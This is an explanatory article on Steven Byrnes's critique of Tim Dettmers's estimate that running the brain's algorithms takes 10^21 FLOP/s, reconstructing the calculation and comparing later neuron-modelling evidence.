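# Steven Byrnes's "Comments on 'The Singularity is Nowhere Near'" and the dispute with Tim Dettmers over brain computation

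## Dettmers's argument and the part that Byrnes disputed

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence and begins to change the world faster than people can follow. Forecasts of its date often compare the computing power of the human brain with that of the machines engineers can build. On 27 July 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers published a long essay on his blog, *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, subtitled in part "Why the Singularity Is Nowhere Near". He estimated the brain's computing power to be so high that he thought a singularity unlikely in this century. In 2021 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who had turned to AI safety, responded with the post "Comments on 'The Singularity is Nowhere Near'". Byrnes disputed Dettmers's estimate for the brain but did not address his forecast about machines.

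Dettmers estimated the brain's computing speed at 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s, or about a thousand billion billion floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and engineers usually measure a computer's speed by how many it performs per second. Dettmers compared the brain with the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, which reached 0.58×10^15 FLOP/s on a benchmark that resembles practical work. His estimate for the brain is about 1.9 million times as large.

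### The two authors

Neither man was a neuroscientist when he took up the question. Dettmers earned a degree in applied mathematics while working as a software engineer in the automation industry, then a master's in computer science at Lugano and a PhD at the University of Washington, which he had not yet started when he wrote the essay. His estimate of how much the brain computes is one of the higher ones, and he has spent most of his career reducing how much AI has to compute. He became known for his work on quantization, which stores a neural network's numbers in fewer bits so that the network runs on cheaper hardware. His best-known products are QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning large language models in this compressed form, and the software library bitsandbytes. Schmidt Sciences' *Tim Dettmers*, a profile of him as one of its fellows, lists an assistant professorship at Carnegie Mellon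 University and a research position at the Allen Institute for AI. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) says that he dropped quantization in August 2024, partly because he saw diminishing returns in it, and began working on AI systems that find and fix bugs in software.

Byrnes has a physics PhD from Berkeley and held a postdoctoral post at Harvard. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory near Boston, on projects ranging from atomic clocks to brain-computer interfaces. He began blogging about the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas) as a hobby in 2019 and made it his job in March 2021, at first on a grant and later at Astera, a research organisation where he is still a research fellow. In his reply to Dettmers, also written in 2021, he warned readers that he had never simulated a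 neuron, though he had simulated many other things.

Byrnes's interest in the brain's computing needs follows from how he expects AGI to arrive. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he explains that he thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* credits him with recasting the whole brain as two interacting systems, one that learns during life and one that steers the learning. On this view, AGI would need about as much computing power as it takes to run the brain's algorithms.

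Dettmers and Byrnes use the term AGI slightly differently. In a comment on the forum LessWrong about five years after the essay, Dettmers required an AGI to respond as a competent human would, without "silly" mistakes. Byrnes means a machine with a learning algorithm like the one he locates in and around the cortex.

### How a signal crosses a neuron

A neuron sends its signal as an electrical pulse along a fibre called the axon. At the axon's endings, the pulse releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which drift across a narrow gap to the next neuron. This junction is called a synapse. Neurotransmitters that fit a receptor on the receiving neuron usually open channels that let charged particles flow in. The charge then spreads towards the cell body along the dendrites, the tree-like extensions that hold almost all of a neuron's synapses. If the cell body becomes positive enough, the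 neuron will usually fire a pulse of its own. A dendrite can also discharge by itself, and this dendritic spike may or may not make the whole neuron fire.

Dettmers thought older estimates of the brain's computation were too low, in large part because of dendritic spikes. The common method multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and the firing rate, which treats a dendrite as little more than a cable. Dettmers thought the dendritic tree does its own processing, and he modelled each neuron as something close to a small convolutional network, the type of artificial neural network that recognises images by passing small filters over them.

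### Three premises and a conclusion

Dettmers was arguing against a forecast by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to match the brain's computing power around 2020 and strong AI, with human-like intelligence or better, to follow by 2030. Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power to find the year it would reach an estimate of the brain's. Dettmers credited him with many accurate predictions but thought both inputs were out of date. He wrote that Kurzweil was using the neuroscience of 2005, and that because knowledge in the field doubles about every year, this was about 0.098% of what neuroscientists knew in 2015. That figure comes from ten doublings. It is hard to say what unit of knowledge is doubling, but the later argument doesn't depend on this claim.

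Dettmers does not number his steps, but the argument comes down to this:

1. Running the algorithms of the human brain takes at least 10^21 FLOP/s.
2. A human-level AI cannot do with much less.
3. Hardware will not supply that much in this century.

Dettmers therefore concludes that a singularity is "unlikely" in this century, assuming that it would need human-level AI first. In a reply to a reader under the essay, he went further and agreed that the whole concept of a singularity is nonsense. His argument is thus mostly about when human-level AI will arrive. He told another reader that it would take at least a century at the current rate of progress.

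Dettmers writes "at least" in the first premise because he considers 10^21 a lower bound. He counted only the electrochemical signalling between and within neurons, leaving out gene regulation, protein signalling, glia (the brain's other main class of cell) and other processes. He also assigned no computation to learning, because nobody knows how the brain learns. But the total is a lower bound only if his count for the signals he included is correct, which Byrnes disputed. If Dettmers's model of those signals requires operations that nobody would have to perform, the true figure could be far below 10^21, however much biology he left out.

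Dettmers gives several reasons for the second premise. He calls the hope that future algorithms will beat the brain's "rather arrogant", given how little anyone understands the brain's. He also argues from evolution. By his account, neurons use so much energy that each species has almost exactly as many as its diet can sustain, and humans could sustain theirs only after they learned to cook. Natural selection should therefore have maximized the information processing done per calorie. He adds that distantly related species share circuits that have survived for hundreds of millions of years, which he takes as a sign that the circuits are optimal for their tasks.

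This is not enough to support the premise. Selection for efficiency favors a brain that runs efficiently on living cells. Silicon has different constraints, so the most efficient way to do something with neurons may be an inefficient way to do it with multiplications on a chip.

Dettmers also objects that the promise of better algorithms is unfalsifiable, since success would prove it but no failure could disprove it. That is a fair complaint about optimists, but he is arguing that something will not happen, so he needs the second premise to be true, and the complaint does not show that it is. He is more careful with a comparison he attributes to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, that aeroplanes fly better than birds even though bird flight is enormously complicated to describe and aeroplane flight is not. Dettmers sees some truth in this. He agrees that AI need not copy the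 brain in every detail and says the question is where to draw the line. Given that concession, the second premise no longer follows from the first and needs a separate argument about which details matter.

The third premise rests on his experience with high-performance computing, particularly with the limits of memory, networks, electricity and transistor size.

### What Byrnes accepted and rejected

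Byrnes highly recommends Dettmers's essay, calls it fun and informative, and says he would not have bothered to respond otherwise.

Byrnes denies the first premise. He thinks Dettmers multiplied quantities that he should have added and allowed too many operations for tracking a neuron's recent past. He offers no figure to replace 10^21. He says the post argues only against that number, and he asks readers not to turn his corrections into "Steve's estimate". For a figure, he defers to Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. By Byrnes's summary, Carlsmith's methods gave results between 10^12 and 10^18 FLOP/s, with 10^21 at the extreme upper end.

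Byrnes only partly answers the second premise. Dettmers had said that the neglected biology would push the true figure even higher. Byrnes replies that complicated biology does not necessarily imply a lot of computation, because a programmer who wants what a biological mechanism achieves can often get it by much simpler means. He does not address the argument from calories and natural selection or the complaint about unfalsifiable promises.

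Byrnes does not address the third premise, writing, "I won't say anything about that here; I'd have to think about it more." Dettmers had hardened his position in the meantime. In a LessWrong comment that Byrnes cites, he wrote that his opinion had not changed in five years and that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". Byrnes does not contest the physics behind this remark.

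If Byrnes is right about the first premise, Dettmers's argument no longer supports its conclusion, because "that much" in the third premise refers to an amount of computation that nobody has shown to be necessary. Even if the brain needs far fewer than 10^21 operations per second, a low enough ceiling on computing power could still keep hardware from matching it. Byrnes does not try to determine whether the limits of chips and networks put the ceiling that low, and he does not claim that a singularity is near.

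### The opening concession and the note of 2025

Before he discusses the number, Byrnes asks whether brain algorithms take a lot of computation to simulate, and answers "Yes! Definitely!" The first of his two examples is a brain-inspired image-recognition model by the AI researcher Dileep George. Researchers had tried it on small images with few categories, such as handwritten digits and the distorted letters of CAPTCHA tests. Nobody had applied it to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images in 20,000 categories, and Byrnes took this as a sign that the model needs a lot of computation.

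His other example is a model of the human visual system by the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and colleagues. They trained it on about 1,000 short films from 100 categories. Each film had eight frames of 256 by 256 pixels, for a total of about 8,000 frames, compared with millions of images in ImageNet. Training still took about 24 hours on 512 linked processor nodes of a campus supercomputer, which Byrnes learned through personal communication. He adds that the real visual system is far larger and more complicated than the model, and that the whole brain is even more so.

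Byrnes argues that this proves little. By "expensive" he means expensive for an ordinary person in 2021, not necessarily by the standards of a big technology company's data centre, of GPT-3, then a leading language model, or of whatever hardware people will have in 2040. Both vision models were also new kinds of algorithm, and their inventors had probably not yet found the adjustments that would make them faster and better. Nobody had designed chips for them, whereas the chips that run ordinary neural networks are built around matrix multiplication, the operation those networks use most. Probably nobody had put much work into making the vision models run well on existing machines either. So he considers it an open question whether brain-like AGI would be expensive for a well-funded industry, and he criticises Dettmers for treating the question as closed.

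The examples are even weaker than Byrnes allowed. Nobody ran George's model on ImageNet, which may reflect the compute required, but may equally reflect a lack of interest when conventional networks already did well there. O'Reilly's 24 hours on a supercomputer measure training compute, the work needed to produce a finished system. Dettmers's 10^21 FLOP/s is an estimate of running compute, the rate at which a finished brain would have to operate, and he expressly left learning out of it. A system can take a lot of compute to train and little to run, so O'Reilly's example is almost no evidence for or against Dettmers's figure.

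In December 2025, Byrnes added a note at the top of the post saying that he had written it when he was just getting started in neuroscience and that he no longer endorses many details in the first section, discussed above. He does not list them, so it is unclear whether he means the two examples, the talk of an open question, or something else. He also does not mention Dettmers's new essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which appeared the same month. He writes that the rest of the post, which begins where he disputes the calculation of 10^21, is "all good" and that he is "more confident in it than ever".

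## The calculation behind 10^21 operations per second

Dettmers reached his figure by multiplying seven numbers:

8.6×10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075×10^21

| Number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8.6×10^10 | Neurons in an adult brain |
| 200 | Timesteps (updates of the simulation) per second, each covering 5 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | Synapses on a typical neuron |
| 5 | Recent timesteps of each synapse's input |
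| 5 | Branches on each dendrite |
| 50 | Dendrites on each neuron |
| 5 | Recent timesteps of each branch's activity |

By this formula, a single neuron takes 62.5 million operations per timestep, or 12.5 billion per second. In *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, Byrnes responds "no way" to the procedure this multiplication implies. At every timestep, a computer would pair each synapse on a neuron with each of the neuron's 250 dendritic branches. For each pair, it would do at least one operation for every combination of one of the synapse's last five states with one of the branch's last five states.

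### A neuron as a convolutional network

Dettmers multiplied the size of a neuron's input by the size of its dendritic tree because he modeled the neuron as a convolutional network. The filter in such a network is a small grid of numbers. At each position in a larger grid of input, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the input numbers beneath them and adds up the results. If the input has N × M numbers and the filter has n × m, this takes about N × M × n × m multiplications. Dettmers cited this rule when Herbert, a reader of his blog, asked why he had multiplied the two sizes.

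Dettmers treats the synapses over five timesteps as the input to a convolution, and the dendritic branches over five timesteps as the filter. Charged particles enter the dendrites at many points and spread to neighbouring areas by a fixed rule, which a convolution can describe. He also compares the way a dendritic spike amplifies signals in nearby branches to max-pooling, the step in which a convolutional network keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

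These similarities do not justify the multiplication. The operation count for an image-recognition network is input size times filter size because the network applies the same filter at every position in the image. Another reader, Rick, pointed out that a neuron in the visual cortex detects something like an edge at one orientation in one part of the visual field, so it resembles a single filter that stays in one place. Each input would then be multiplied by one number in the filter per timestep, not 1,250. Dettmers agreed that a single filter was the best interpretation and that this would change his estimate, but he did not give a new estimate.

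Herbert then pointed out that a synapse sits on one branch and directly affects the voltage only there. Dettmers admitted this was a problem and called his approach "ugly". He still thought it was a fair approximation, because he knew of no better way to fit neurons, deep learning and digital computers into a single model.

Dettmers's choice of five timesteps is also shaky. He started from the 80 to 200 milliseconds that people need to recognise an object reliably, converted this to 2.4 to 6 frames of video at 30 frames per second, and chose 5. But his total assumes 200 timesteps per second, so five timesteps cover only 25 milliseconds. If he had used 30 per second throughout, the total would have been 1.6×10^20. If he had used 200 throughout, he would have needed 16 to 40 timesteps of history, and because the formula multiplies by that number twice, the total would have been 10 to 64 times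 as large. Recognition time is also an odd measure of how long charge lingers in one neuron, since the signal passes through many neurons before the object is recognised.

### Byrnes's three objections

Byrnes's main objection is to multiplying synapses by branches. A randomly chosen synapse is usually not on a randomly chosen branch, or even on the same dendrite, and he sees no reason for an operation that involves both. Distant parts of the dendritic tree do influence each other, but a program can handle this in stages, by summing the synapses on each branch, combining the branches, and passing the result to the cell body. It needs only a summary of one dendrite's activity, such as whether it is spiking, to update another. The number of operations then grows with the number of synapses plus the number of branches.

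Neuroscientists' simulators already use the branching shape of the dendrites to save work. The standard Hines method solves the equations for a neuron's voltage by working from the tips of the dendrites to the cell body and back, so the work grows in proportion to the number of segments. *A GPU-based computational framework that bridges neuron simulation and artificial intelligence* describes a method that spreads this work over a graphics chip (GPU) and runs 60 to 1,500 times faster than the classic simulator NEURON, with identical accuracy.

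Byrnes also rejects the 5 × 5 = 25 operations for the neuron's recent past. He would store a set of quantities that describe the neuron's present state, and update them at each timestep from their old values and the new input. For example, if a tenth of the charge in a dendrite leaks away per timestep, the new charge is 0.9 times the old charge plus whatever has just arrived. The old charge already reflects all earlier input, so the program never has to look that input up again. The update takes one multiplication and one addition, however long the charge lasts. Byrnes therefore replaces 25 with "a factor of order 1", though he admits that 25 is arguably also a factor of order 1.

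Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) come close to directly comparing the two approaches in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They tried to reproduce, at millisecond resolution, the output of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a large type of cell in the cortex. Earlier researchers had needed about 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the cell's spikes well with a convolutional network, which works from a window of past input. An LSTM, an older type of network that stores a state, needed 266,000. The new model, which also stores a state, needed 53,000, or 8,000 when Spieler and colleagues first summed neighbouring synapses into branches, much as Byrnes proposes.

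This is good evidence for both of Byrnes's points, with some limits. The target was a simulation of only one type of neuron, not a real neuron. Parameter counts also don't measure operations, although the stored-state model predicted better for a given amount of compute too. That model needed about 20 stored quantities to match the neuron closely, which is more than simplified neuron models typically use but very few compared with 10,000 synapses.

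Byrnes's last objection concerns sparsity. In a typical timestep, he writes, most synapses have received no signal for hundreds of milliseconds, so a program could skip them and save another factor of ten or so. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) attributes this inactivity to the brain's energy budget of 10 to 20 watts, which favours slow and highly sparse firing. It also lists dense operations, in which a chip processes whole blocks of numbers at once, as a basic constraint on GPUs, so skipping scattered synapses may not make a GPU much faster even though it reduces the number of operations needed.

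### The disputed firing rate

In describing the older method of estimating the brain's computation, Dettmers gives the average neuron's firing rate as 200 per second. Critics disputed this figure long before Byrnes wrote. An early critic objected that neurons fire less than once per second on average. In the blog comments, Witali Dunin-Barkowski put the average for granule cells, the most numerous neurons in the brain, at about 10 per second. He estimated that such a cell needs fewer than 10^4 operations per second, whereas Dettmers's total works out to 10^10 per neuron. Dettmers replied that he had made some errors and would fix them within days, but the essay still gives the same total.

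Byrnes takes 200 to be the number of timesteps per second and thinks this is about the right order of magnitude. On that reading, a low firing rate is no reason to reduce the number, because a simulation needs fine time resolution to register when a spike arrives, even if spikes are rare. A low firing rate does mean that more synapses are silent in each timestep. If a neuron fires once per second, its synapses carry a new signal in only one timestep out of 200, so Byrnes's tenfold reduction for sparsity looks modest. Reducing 200 to 1 and also dividing by ten for sparsity would correct for the low firing rate twice.

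Dettmers offered one argument that bears on sparsity, telling Herbert that dendrites, like whole neurons, process information even when they do not fire. That is a reason to keep updating each neuron's dendritic branches, but there are only 250 of them. It is a weaker reason to perform an operation for each of 10,000 synapses that have received no input.

### What the corrections add up to

Byrnes estimates that his objections together reduce the figure by a factor of about 50,000. He does not show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Multiplying 10,000 synapses by 250 branches gives 2,500,000, while adding them gives 10,250, which is about 244 times smaller. Removing the factor of 25 for history and allowing a factor of 10 for sparsity brings the total reduction to about 61,000. Most of this comes from replacing multiplication with addition, so the result does not depend heavily on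 the sparsity estimate.

Dividing 10^21 by 50,000 gives about 2×10^16 FLOP/s. Byrnes sensibly warns against treating such a figure as his own estimate. He accepted Dettmers's figures of 200 timesteps and 10,000 synapses without much scrutiny, and one operation per synapse and per branch is close to the minimum for any simulation.

The model by Spieler and colleagues gives a sense of how far off the corrected figure could be. They do not scale it up to a brain, but if a computer used each of the model's 8,000 parameters for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, for all 86 billion neurons, it would perform about 1.4×10^18 FLOP/s. That is 64 times the corrected figure and still almost 800 times less than Dettmers's. This estimate is probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are much simpler than a pyramidal cell.

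### Why Dettmers preferred convolution

Dettmers knew of methods that need less computation. Brain simulations usually describe the flow of charge with differential equations and can solve them by Euler's method, which calculates how fast each quantity is changing, advances it by a small step and repeats. This is a form of the state updating that Byrnes recommends. Dettmers called Euler's method very efficient and accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. But he objected that "we generally cannot learn parameters from a method like this", which he took to mean that such a simulation could not form meaningful memories. He based his estimate on convolution because a convolutional network can learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how each parameter should change.

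This was wrong even in 2015 as a general claim about methods that update a state. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM from 1997, carry a stored state from one step to the next and learn by backpropagation. State-space models, a newer family of networks for long sequences, also update a state and are trainable. The neuron model by Spieler and colleagues is trainable too, and *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of such neurons.

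Dettmers had a stronger case about detailed simulations of biological neurons. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Jaxley* that existing simulators could not do backpropagation, so researchers relied on alternatives such as genetic algorithms, which do not scale to models with many parameters. Their simulator, Jaxley, learns by backpropagation and solves the equations with an implicit Euler method, a more stable relative of the one Dettmers described. They used it to train a network of detailed neurons with 100,000 parameters on a computer-vision task. In a separate test with 2,000 neurons and a million synapses, Jaxley took 144 seconds to calculate how 3.2 million parameters should change, which they estimate would have taken more than two years without backpropagation.

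Such simulations still require a lot of computation. Running the 2,000 neurons for 200 milliseconds of simulated time took 21 seconds on a powerful GPU, about 100 times slower than real time. *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation* likewise says that the computational demands of realistic dendrites severely limit their use. But Dettmers rejected Euler's method because he mistakenly thought it could not learn, not because it required too much computation.

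Even if Dettmers had been right about learning, that would not have justified his figure, which covers only the compute needed to run a system. An engineer could train a system with a method that takes a lot of compute, then run the result with one that takes less.

### The inputs and the Purkinje cells

Dettmers's reference figures do not match the numbers in his formula. He lists about 10 trillion synapses and 300 billion dendrites for the whole adult brain. His formula uses 10,000 synapses and 50 dendrites for each of 86 billion neurons, which comes to 860 trillion synapses and 4.3 trillion dendrites. With the listed totals, the formula would give about 9×10^17 operations per second, less than a thousandth of his estimate.

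The listed number of synapses is probably the mistake. Dettmers also writes that neurons in the cerebrum, about a quarter of the brain's total, have 5,000 to 15,000 synapses each, and even the low end of that range implies more than 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes noticed that the research group AI Impacts puts the average at 2,000 to 3,000 per neuron, but he accepted 10,000 as "close enough".

A bigger problem is that neurons differ too much for a typical one to be a good guide. Dettmers gives separate dimensions for two types of cell in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. About 50 billion of its neurons are granule cells, tiny neurons with about 15 inputs, 4 dendrites and 3 branches per dendrite. Only about 100 million are Purkinje cells, which have about 100,000 inputs, 1,000 dendrites and 10 branches per dendrite. He published his table of results as an image, but the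 dimensions in his text are enough for a reconstruction:

- Purkinje cells: 10^8 × 200 × (100,000 × 5) × (10 × 1,000 × 5) = 5×10^20
- Granule cells: 5×10^10 × 200 × (15 × 5) × (3 × 4 × 5) = 4.5×10^16

By these figures, Purkinje cells alone would account for almost half of 10^21, although only about one neuron in 860 is a Purkinje cell. They would do 11,000 times as much computation as all the granule cells combined. Herbert had also noticed this and wrote that the estimate seemed to depend entirely on Purkinje cells.

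Purkinje cells dominate Dettmers's estimate because he multiplies synapses by branches. A Purkinje cell has 10 times as many synapses as his typical neuron and 40 times as many branches, so it counts 400 times as much. If he had added synapses to branches and used a stored state, all the Purkinje cells together would need about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain's total on the same basis. With addition, his figures would no longer support his strange belief that the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation while the cerebrum carries out almost all of its important functions.

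One reader, Takuya Matsuda, reported that researchers in Japan had simulated a cat's cerebellum with a billion neurons in real time, on a supercomputer capable of 2×10^15 FLOP/s. By Dettmers's formula, a billion neurons need 1.25×10^19 FLOP/s, about 6,000 times as much. Dettmers replied that such models are too simplistic and reveal little about what the brain is doing. That is a reasonable doubt about the simulation, but it does not show that the missing detail would require 6,000 times as much computation.

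### Other criticisms from readers

Takayuki Muranushi had anticipated part of Byrnes's argument in the comments on the blog. Dettmers had written that a convolution over two dimensions is the same as a convolution over one followed by a convolution over the other. Muranushi replied that a program could then store the intermediate result, so a 3 × 4 filter would take 3 + 4 operations instead of 3 × 4. He applied this to the time dimension but still multiplied synapses by branches, and got 4.4×10^19 operations per second, about 24 times less than Dettmers's figure. Daniel Smith then pointed out that the shortcut works only for filters that can be separated this way. Dettmers thanked him and promised to update the mathematics. Smith's correction also weakens Muranushi's figure, but Byrnes's version does not depend on separable filters.

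Dirk Bruere used the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, to calculate that the brain could perform at most around 10^22 operations per second, and probably far fewer. The limit is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. His argument also counts against the figure of 10^21, even though it is below his maximum. If a 20-watt brain performed 10^21 floating-point operations per second, each would have enough energy to erase about six bits, and an ordinary floating-point multiplication on a chip erases many more. So the brain almost certainly does not literally perform 10^21 such operations per second. A digital computer might still need that many to imitate it, because imitating a physical process in detail can take more operations than the process itself performs.

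One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Byrnes's post, observed more generally that the computation needed to simulate a brain in one way is an upper bound on what human-level AI needs, because another way may need less. Even if some part of the brain performs a convolution, for instance, a programmer could use the fast Fourier transform, which often gets the same result with fewer operations. Dettmers needs a lower bound to show that human-level AI is out of reach, and his method cannot produce one. Another reader thought the analysis would be much more reasonable as an estimate for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software.

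Anton had raised a similar objection with Dettmers directly. He wrote that engineers have models of a single transistor that take a lot of computation to run, but that this amount doesn't measure what the transistor can compute. Dettmers called this a good point and "quite right". He still thought a computationally rich model was reasonable, because both brains and artificial networks may have to do a lot of useless processing to produce something useful.

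## How much of a neuron's biology an AI would have to compute

The total could still be high after correcting Dettmers's multiplication, because the biology he left out might also need a great deal of computation. He lists twelve omissions, including protein signalling, gene regulation, electrical synapses, glia and dendritic spines, which are small mushroom-shaped bumps that hold synapses and store charge. He estimates the effect of only one, the pulses that travel backwards through a neuron, which he thinks might almost double the total. Elsewhere he writes that gene regulation and protein synthesis add "orders of magnitude" of complexity, but he gives no calculation.

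Dettmers says a human cell holds about 10 billion proteins. A neurotransmitter can set off a chain of reactions among them that switches on a gene, and the resulting protein changes how the neuron responds. He compares this to a programmer finding a software library, installing it and using its functions. He concludes that a single neuron is probably more complex than a convolutional network.

But he also says that this machinery serves slower demands, lasting minutes to hours. Suppose computing a change in a neuron's gene activity took a billion operations and had to be done once an hour. That would average about 280,000 operations per second, while his formula already includes 12.5 billion per second for each neuron. Each hourly change would have to take about 45 trillion operations to double his total.

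Dettmers thinks nobody will match the brain with less computation than it uses, partly because the brain has a tight energy budget and the promise of better algorithms is unfalsifiable. He also points to the brain's many hundreds of types of neuron, each with its own function. He likens this variety to a careful combination of 10,000 different convolutional architectures, and doubts that anything with a simple general architecture could do as well.

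Byrnes has some sympathy with this view of the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he writes that he often prefers the brain's design to the alternatives people propose, and that dropping irrelevant tasks such as smell would save perhaps a factor of two. He expects larger differences to come from the hardware, since the same algorithm may suit chips much better than neurons, or much worse. His example is the cerebellum, which he regards as a massive workaround for slow nerve signals. If he is right, a computer could do without most of the cerebellum, where Dettmers places almost all of the brain's computation.

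### Complicated mechanisms with simple functions

Byrnes's main reply to the list of omissions is that a mechanism that is hard to understand can have a simple function. Biology makes oscillators out of neural circuits that generations of neuroscientists have failed to understand, but a programmer who needs an oscillation can write one line of code, y = sin(ωt).

He had made this argument earlier, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. His example was a circuit of about thirty neurons that produces rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have mapped its connections but, according to a book Byrnes quotes, they still cannot fully explain how it works after decades of study. He says he did not check the book's references. He also describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit of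 37 logic gates. The circuit performed a task that seemed impossible with so few parts, apparently by exploiting stray electrical effects that no engineer would have used.

Byrnes expects natural selection to have exploited neurons and glia in the same way. In a footnote, he guesses that removing the glia would break many of the brain's computations, but that if the brain had evolved without glia, it would have developed circuits that do the same things. He says he knows almost nothing about glia.

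Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined the same stomach circuit, and his findings partly support Byrnes. Fairly simple neuron models reproduce the circuit's rhythms, and very different synapse strengths and cell properties lead to similar rhythms, so a copy need not match any one animal exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its mechanisms also help it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most computer models cannot do. Replacing the circuit with a sine function would omit those transitions, so a programmer would first have to know whether they matter.

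Byrnes's second argument is close to Anton's point that only a tiny part of a transistor's physical complexity contributes to useful computation. In 2023 Byrnes extended the idea to a whole device. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also multiply them by simulating the chip of a pocket calculator, but this takes orders of magnitude longer because the laptop has to track thousands of transistors and wires.

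In December 2025 Byrnes added a real example to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, with a clock 1,000 times as fast. Yet PCs of the 1990s had run good-enough copies at 25 megahertz. Those copies sometimes got pixels wrong and needed patches for particular games, but the games were recognisably the same. The perfectly faithful copy therefore needed a clock about 120 times as fast as the good-enough copies did.

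These comparisons refute the idea that complicated biology must mean a lot of computation, but they don't show how much of a neuron's complexity a programmer could leave out. Engineers designed the calculator and the console, so they know what a copy has to preserve, and anyone can see when a game goes wrong. For most neural circuits, nobody knows what task they perform. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter anything in the chip, but still could not recover how it organises its processing. Much of a neuron's detail may be irrelevant, but neuroscientists cannot yet say which parts.

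### The learning algorithm and the learned model

In his third argument, Byrnes notes that people can learn rocket engineering even though it resembles our ancestors' environment only in very general ways: patterns tend to recur, things are often made of other things, and patterns tend to be localised in time and space. An algorithm that can learn rocket engineering must therefore rely on assumptions roughly as general as these. Byrnes does not see how such an algorithm could be impossibly intricate, though he calls this an intuition and not a rigorous argument.

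Byrnes applies this only to the learning algorithm. The learned model, which in an engineer would include everything they know about rockets, can be arbitrarily complex. He separates the two because programmers would have to find the learning algorithm but would not have to write the model, which the algorithm would build from experience. He therefore thinks the algorithm's complexity matters most for predicting when AGI will arrive.

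In the earlier post, Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm's nervous system. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities to aim for, whereas any detail of the worm might be a side effect or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations. He is less confident about the human brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks hold evolved instincts that may have no tidy explanation. Carlsmith reports that researchers had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986 but had still not built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. A lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

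The rocket argument is a reasonable reply to Dettmers's doubts about simple architectures but a poor one to his compute estimate, because a simple algorithm can produce a model that takes a lot of computation to run. The rules for training a large language model are short compared with the billions of parameters they set, and the compute needed to run the model depends mostly on those parameters. Byrnes could be right that the learning algorithm is simple even if a trained AGI needed 10^21 FLOP/s.

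### Imitating a single cortical neuron

The strongest evidence for Dettmers's view of the neuron came after his essay. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one pyramidal neuron, millisecond by millisecond. In the version of their study published in 2021, they needed a convolutional network of five to eight layers.

Carlsmith estimated how much computation this would imply for a whole brain, using a seven-layer network from their 2020 preprint. Its first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 timesteps in each of 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers bring the total to roughly 10 million per millisecond of activity. Counting an addition with each multiplication, that is about 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2×10^21 for 100 billion neurons. This is about twice Dettmers's figure,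 which he reached by a completely different method.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed their effects from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the rest. That supports Dettmers's belief that a dendrite is more than a cable, since NMDA receptors make its response to combined inputs much more complicated.

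Carlsmith did not treat the result as strong evidence for such a high requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a much smaller network might be enough. Carlsmith also pointed out that a system is not necessarily as capable as the machine needed to predict it, as with a hurricane and a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed a direct test in which a living neuron would be taught a task their network could do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

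The smaller network is the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, the stored-state model that Spieler and colleagues introduced in 2023. The table compares it with other neuron models, each scaled up to a whole brain. Its figure is the rough estimate worked out earlier from its 8,000 parameters, and the other figures are Carlsmith's.

| Model used for every neuron | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron | 10^24 (very rough) |
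| Seven-layer convolutional network | 10^21 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 10^18 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic equations for a neuron's electrical currents | 10^17 |
| Izhikevich model, a simplified spiking neuron | 10^15 |
| ReLU, the simple threshold operation in many artificial networks | 10^13 |

The first three models produce nearly the same output from the same inputs, but the amount of computation they need differs by a factor of about a million. This is much better evidence for Byrnes's position than the calculator, because it concerns neurons. It also shows why the seven-layer network could never have set a lower bound, since its size reflected the best method researchers had found by then. The three models that need the least computation leave out behaviour that the others capture, and nobody knows how much of that behaviour the brain needs.

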